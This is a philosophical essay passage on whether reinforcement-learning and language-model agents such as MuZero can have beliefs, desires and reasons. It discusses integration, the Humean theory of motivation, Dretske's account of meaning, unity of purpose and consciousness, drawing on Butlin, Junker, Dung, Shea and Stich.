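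Information about the present situation is less isolated. If MuZero's latent state has a feature for an open door, the networks that predict the next state, reward, value and policy all receive it. Information in a language-model agent's written record is even less isolated. The agent can read "the key is in the bedroom" alongside any other sentence, and can add it to the record after seeing the key or being told where it is.

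The best reply to the isolation objection is that a person's motor predictions are isolated from the person's many beliefs, whereas a game-playing agent has no separate set of beliefs for its world model to be isolated from. The whole agent acts on the information in its world model. A critic could answer that the whole agent is then like a motor system without a person. An assessor has to decide between these descriptions by checking how many different ways the agent can use its information. The comparison with the motor system is fair if the agent uses the maze's layout only to steer, but much less convincing if it also uses the layout to work out where someone else will go or which door must be locked.

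Requiring complete integration would be too strict. People don't draw every inference their beliefs allow, and *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that both their verbal and their non-verbal states meet such standards imperfectly. The inferences don't have to involve sentences either. Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, argues that people can reason with cognitive maps, but adds that a reasoner must take the conclusion to be supported by the earlier steps, and the four tests don't check whether an agent does this.

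### What could play the part of desire

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, describes the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the person a reason to change the world. If an agent has nothing that works like a desire, its informational states lack what beliefs need to motivate action.

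The reward signal is a poor candidate because it is a number that arrives after an action, and a trained agent with frozen weights can keep acting without it. The reward predictor and the value network are better candidates because they are part of the agent and rank outcomes, but they also change to fit the world. If food unexpectedly gives a reward of 0, training lowers the prediction, much as evidence corrects a false belief.

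A goal input fits the description of desire more closely. An agent with the goal of getting behind a door keeps acting until it gets there, and it keeps that goal even if the door is shut. Someone else supplies the goal, but animals don't choose to be hungry either. A desire can come from outside and still combine with information to produce an action.

Junker and colleagues count reinforcement learning among the frameworks that fit the Humean theory, because it represents probabilities and values separately. The maze agent's table clearly separates them. Whether a trained network does too depends on the results of the decoupling test.

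Some theorists deny that an agent needs one kind of state to inform it and another to motivate it. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and reduces its errors either by changing the predictions or by acting. Andy Clark treats desires as predictions of this kind. A hungry animal predicts that it has eaten, the prediction is wrong, and the animal makes it true by eating. If all motivation works like this, the same kind of state both informs and motivates, so Starzak and Newen's first condition would be hard for anyone to meet, including people.

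Junker and colleagues discuss an objection by Colin Klein. Suppose an animal drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water." It must keep this prediction despite the contrary evidence of long periods of thirst without water, but it should give the prediction up on learning that the water is contaminated. Exceptions like this would soon become too complicated to build in. An animal whose desires are separate from its beliefs can stop wanting the water and keep its beliefs about where the water is.

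A newer version of predictive processing avoids much of this problem. The agent compares possible policies by a quantity called expected free energy:

$$\text{expected free energy} = \text{expected ambiguity} + \text{risk}$$

The first term is lower for policies that should bring useful information, and the second is lower for policies that should bring the agent closer to the outcomes it prefers. The agent favours policies with a low total. As Junker explains, standard programs store the preferred outcomes separately from what the agent has learned about its environment. An agent that prefers red can explore a world where everything is blue, learn to expect blue, and still prefer red. The preferred outcomes therefore work like desires, although researchers in this field often call them "prior beliefs".

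Storing preferences separately from expectations isn't enough to make them independent. Junker describes simulations by Sajid and colleagues (2021) in which an agent learned its preferences by the same method as its expectations, so it came to prefer whatever it observed most often. In places where obstacles were more common than the goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker compares the agent to a diner who tries dishes at random, happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than the rest, and concludes that spaghetti must be their favourite. An assessor could test whether a machine's preferences are independent of its expectations by keeping it in the blue world for a long time and then offering it something red.

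### Meaning for the agent and for its designers

A critic might also say that the agent's states mean something only to people. We can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use them as a record of its age. Perhaps a researcher can likewise read "key in the bedroom" from a latent state that the agent doesn't use as a record of where the key is.

Fred Dretske's answer is that a state acquires meaning for a system when the system learns to use it. As Butlin presents the account, it has three conditions:

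1. Internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird pecks at red pellets, finds that they taste good, and learns to peck whenever its visual system enters the state that red pellets cause. On Dretske's view, that state now represents red pellets, and a bird in that state believes that they are there. A thermostat doesn't have beliefs on this view, because its maker connected the temperature reading to the heating, whereas the bird learned its connection.

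Butlin objects that these conditions are too weak to define an agent. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learns to give the label "panda" when it is in states correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets all three conditions but doesn't pursue any goal. Butlin therefore requires that the learning process be sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a series of interactions. AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's turn at the fork determines what it meets afterwards. The agent can learn to take an unrewarded step to get a later reward.

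Butlin's amendment is about agency, not meaning, but it helps answer the critic. The agent's state affects whether the agent succeeds at something, so the information is useful to the agent as well as to an observer.

Model-based agents can meet Butlin's condition. His example is R-Max, which learns tables of transitions and rewards, much like the maze agent's, and searches a fixed number of steps ahead. A program that only plans, using a model its programmer supplied, doesn't qualify because it hasn't learned anything. An agent with frozen weights still qualifies, since its past learning explains what it does now. But a network trained by supervised learning to copy that agent's moves doesn't qualify, even if the two behave identically. Someone who adopts this view therefore has to know how an agent was trained, as well as how it performs, to decide whether it qualifies.

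This raises a problem for the language-model agents that Kumar and colleagues tested, because programmers designed the agents' written record by hand. The language model learned to use sentences like those in the record, but Butlin argues that learning to predict text is much like AlexNet's training, because the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. Further training by reinforcement learning might supply what is missing.

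Dretske's conditions can't replace the four tests, because they link a type of state to a type of output. The bird's state could be a pushmi-pullyu representation that only makes it peck. The conditions are better as an additional requirement, though the case for that is incomplete. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the links must come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin grants Dretske the learning requirement without fully defending it, and accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't immediately be an agent. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has reason to doubt that a machine's history determines whether it has beliefs.

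### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that agents that search ahead with a model can act for reasons. If the maze agent's goal is food, the fact that left leads to food is a reason to turn left, and the agent turns left because it represents that fact.

The argument applies to MuZero, which searches before it acts, but not to a standard Dreamer. It may also apply to the model-free Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues studied. That agent seems to build plans in two main ways, one of which is to start from a box and extend the route step by step towards a target. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes this sort of ability even more central by defining agency as the capacity to model the results of one's possible actions.

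Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. The worry is that if calculating outcomes were enough for acting for reasons, the brain's motor calculations might count too. The reasons must be reasons for the system itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* similarly defines a motivating reason as one that counts in favour of an action "in the agent's eyes". A defender of Butlin could say that MuZero's search does connect the fact with the action, since simulating the trip to the food raises the score for turning left. But MuZero can't think about that connection and decide that it is a bad reason.

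Dung's suggestion that an agent may need to reflect on its reasons in this way is about intentional agency, not belief. On Dung's account, beliefs and reflection are together enough for intentional agency, and there may be other ways to achieve it. Starzak and Newen's conditions for belief don't include reflection, so an agent that never considers its reasons could still have beliefs.

Butterfill (2001) describes a middle position in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*. Some actions are "information-based but unreflective", meaning that they happen because they are in fact reasonable, while others happen partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable. If you run for the last bus as it is about to leave, you may hope to reach it in time or that the driver will see you and wait, but you probably don't consider which of these is your reason. Your running is still purposive and depends on information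 about the bus. Infants, dogs and rats also act purposively without any sign of reflecting on reasons. Butlin's agents seem to act in this way too, which would explain why their behaviour looks reasoned even though they don't meet Dung's stricter standard.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) defends a thinner notion of intention that doesn't require a world model. It compares model-free agents to people acting quickly and from habit, who can still act intentionally. It uses R. A. Duff's legal definition, on which someone acts with the intention of causing a result if they want it, believe the action might cause it, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward for the result could provide the desire, and that training could provide both the belief and the acting on it, by making successful actions more likely.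 But they admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", since the agent has no model with which to predict what its action will do.

Duff also offers a test that relies less on belief, in which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. Ashton and Franklin propose a version of this test for agents with value functions, which checks for something like disappointment. If the maze agent expects 9 from turning left and then finds no food, its temporal-difference error is negative. That error might show what the agent was aiming at, but a Q-learning agent would pass the test without storing where the turn leads. Intention in this sense is therefore weak evidence of belief. It may still be important in law, because offences such as fraud depend on intent.

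### Consistency and unity of purpose

An agent could have many states that carry good information and still work against itself. It might fetch the key for one goal, put it back for another, and fetch it again. Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026) that agents need mechanisms to prevent this. Accounts based on the intentional stance require some coherence, because under them an agent counts as having beliefs and goals only if its behaviour forms a sensible pattern. Accounts based on real internal states, like Starzak and Newen's, don't guarantee coherence, since each state could have its content independently of the others.

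In Shea's example, a guest at a buffet wants to eat a lot but also wants the respect of friends. The guest has to weigh the two goals in a fairly stable way to do well at either. The risk that an agent's actions will undermine one another grows as its methods of choosing them become more sophisticated.

An agent that maximises a single reward has some unity by design, because the reward determines how much each outcome counts. This is less true of an agent that receives a different goal every few minutes, or of a language-model agent that reads a long list of aims. An assessor could give such an agent two competing goals, vary their order and wording, and check whether it makes the same trade-off each time.

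Shea's requirement is mainly about agency, and Shea notes that substantial incoherence is normal in people. Unstable trade-offs wouldn't show that an agent lacks beliefs about where the key is. Inconsistent information is more relevant to belief. If an agent acts as if the key is in the kitchen when it wants to open the door, but in the bedroom when it wants to tidy up, it probably has two narrow states instead of one belief that serves both goals.

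### Does belief require consciousness?

Stich's other mark of belief is access to consciousness. When asked about something they believe, cooperative adults can normally say that it is true, and they have a characteristic experience of being aware of the belief. Psychoanalysts describe unconscious beliefs, but these fit the pattern if something is blocking access that the person would otherwise have. Stich thinks we would be much more reluctant to count a state as a belief if it were by nature closed to awareness. If an agent has no experiences, all its states are closed to awareness in this way.

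In people, the states that are accessible to consciousness are usually also the ones that combine freely with others in inference. Stich suspected that this was no accident but didn't know what explained it. A blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, tries to separate accessibility from integration. In its example, you consciously judge that a rule of grammar holds, and you believe that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but you aren't disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. The post argues that accessibility, not integration, is what makes a state a belief. If so, the recombination test measures the wrong thing. But the example could also describe someone who has a belief and fails to use it, and it doesn't show that a well-integrated state without consciousness wouldn't be a belief.

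The second case is the one that matters for machines. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* describes it using a "cognitive zombie", a creature that can think but cannot be conscious. Functionalists have little reason to deny that such a creature has beliefs if its states respond to evidence, combine with one another and guide action in the right ways. People will disagree if they think that the experience of being aware of a fact is part of believing it, and more evidence about how the states function won't change their minds.

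Dung has a practical reason for defining agency without mentioning consciousness. Consciousness is notoriously hard to study, so judgements about agency would become just as contestable if they depended on it. This is a good reason to test for the other features first, but it isn't evidence that belief is possible without consciousness. Dung acknowledges that it is controversial to assume that even intentional agency is possible without it.

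An agent's reports can't easily settle the matter. Stich describes an experiment in which men found a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, though they couldn't say what was different. Some might have noticed the difference if an experimenter had drawn their attention to the pupils, but Stich thinks this would have created a new belief instead of revealing one they already had. Similarly, when a language model correctly answers a question about a wall, the question may have produced the information. Even if the model already had the information, the answer shows only that the model could report it, which it might do without having any experience.

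If belief requires consciousness, an agent that passed all four tests would have states that function in many ways like beliefs. Whether they were beliefs would depend on whether the agent was conscious, which the tests can't establish.
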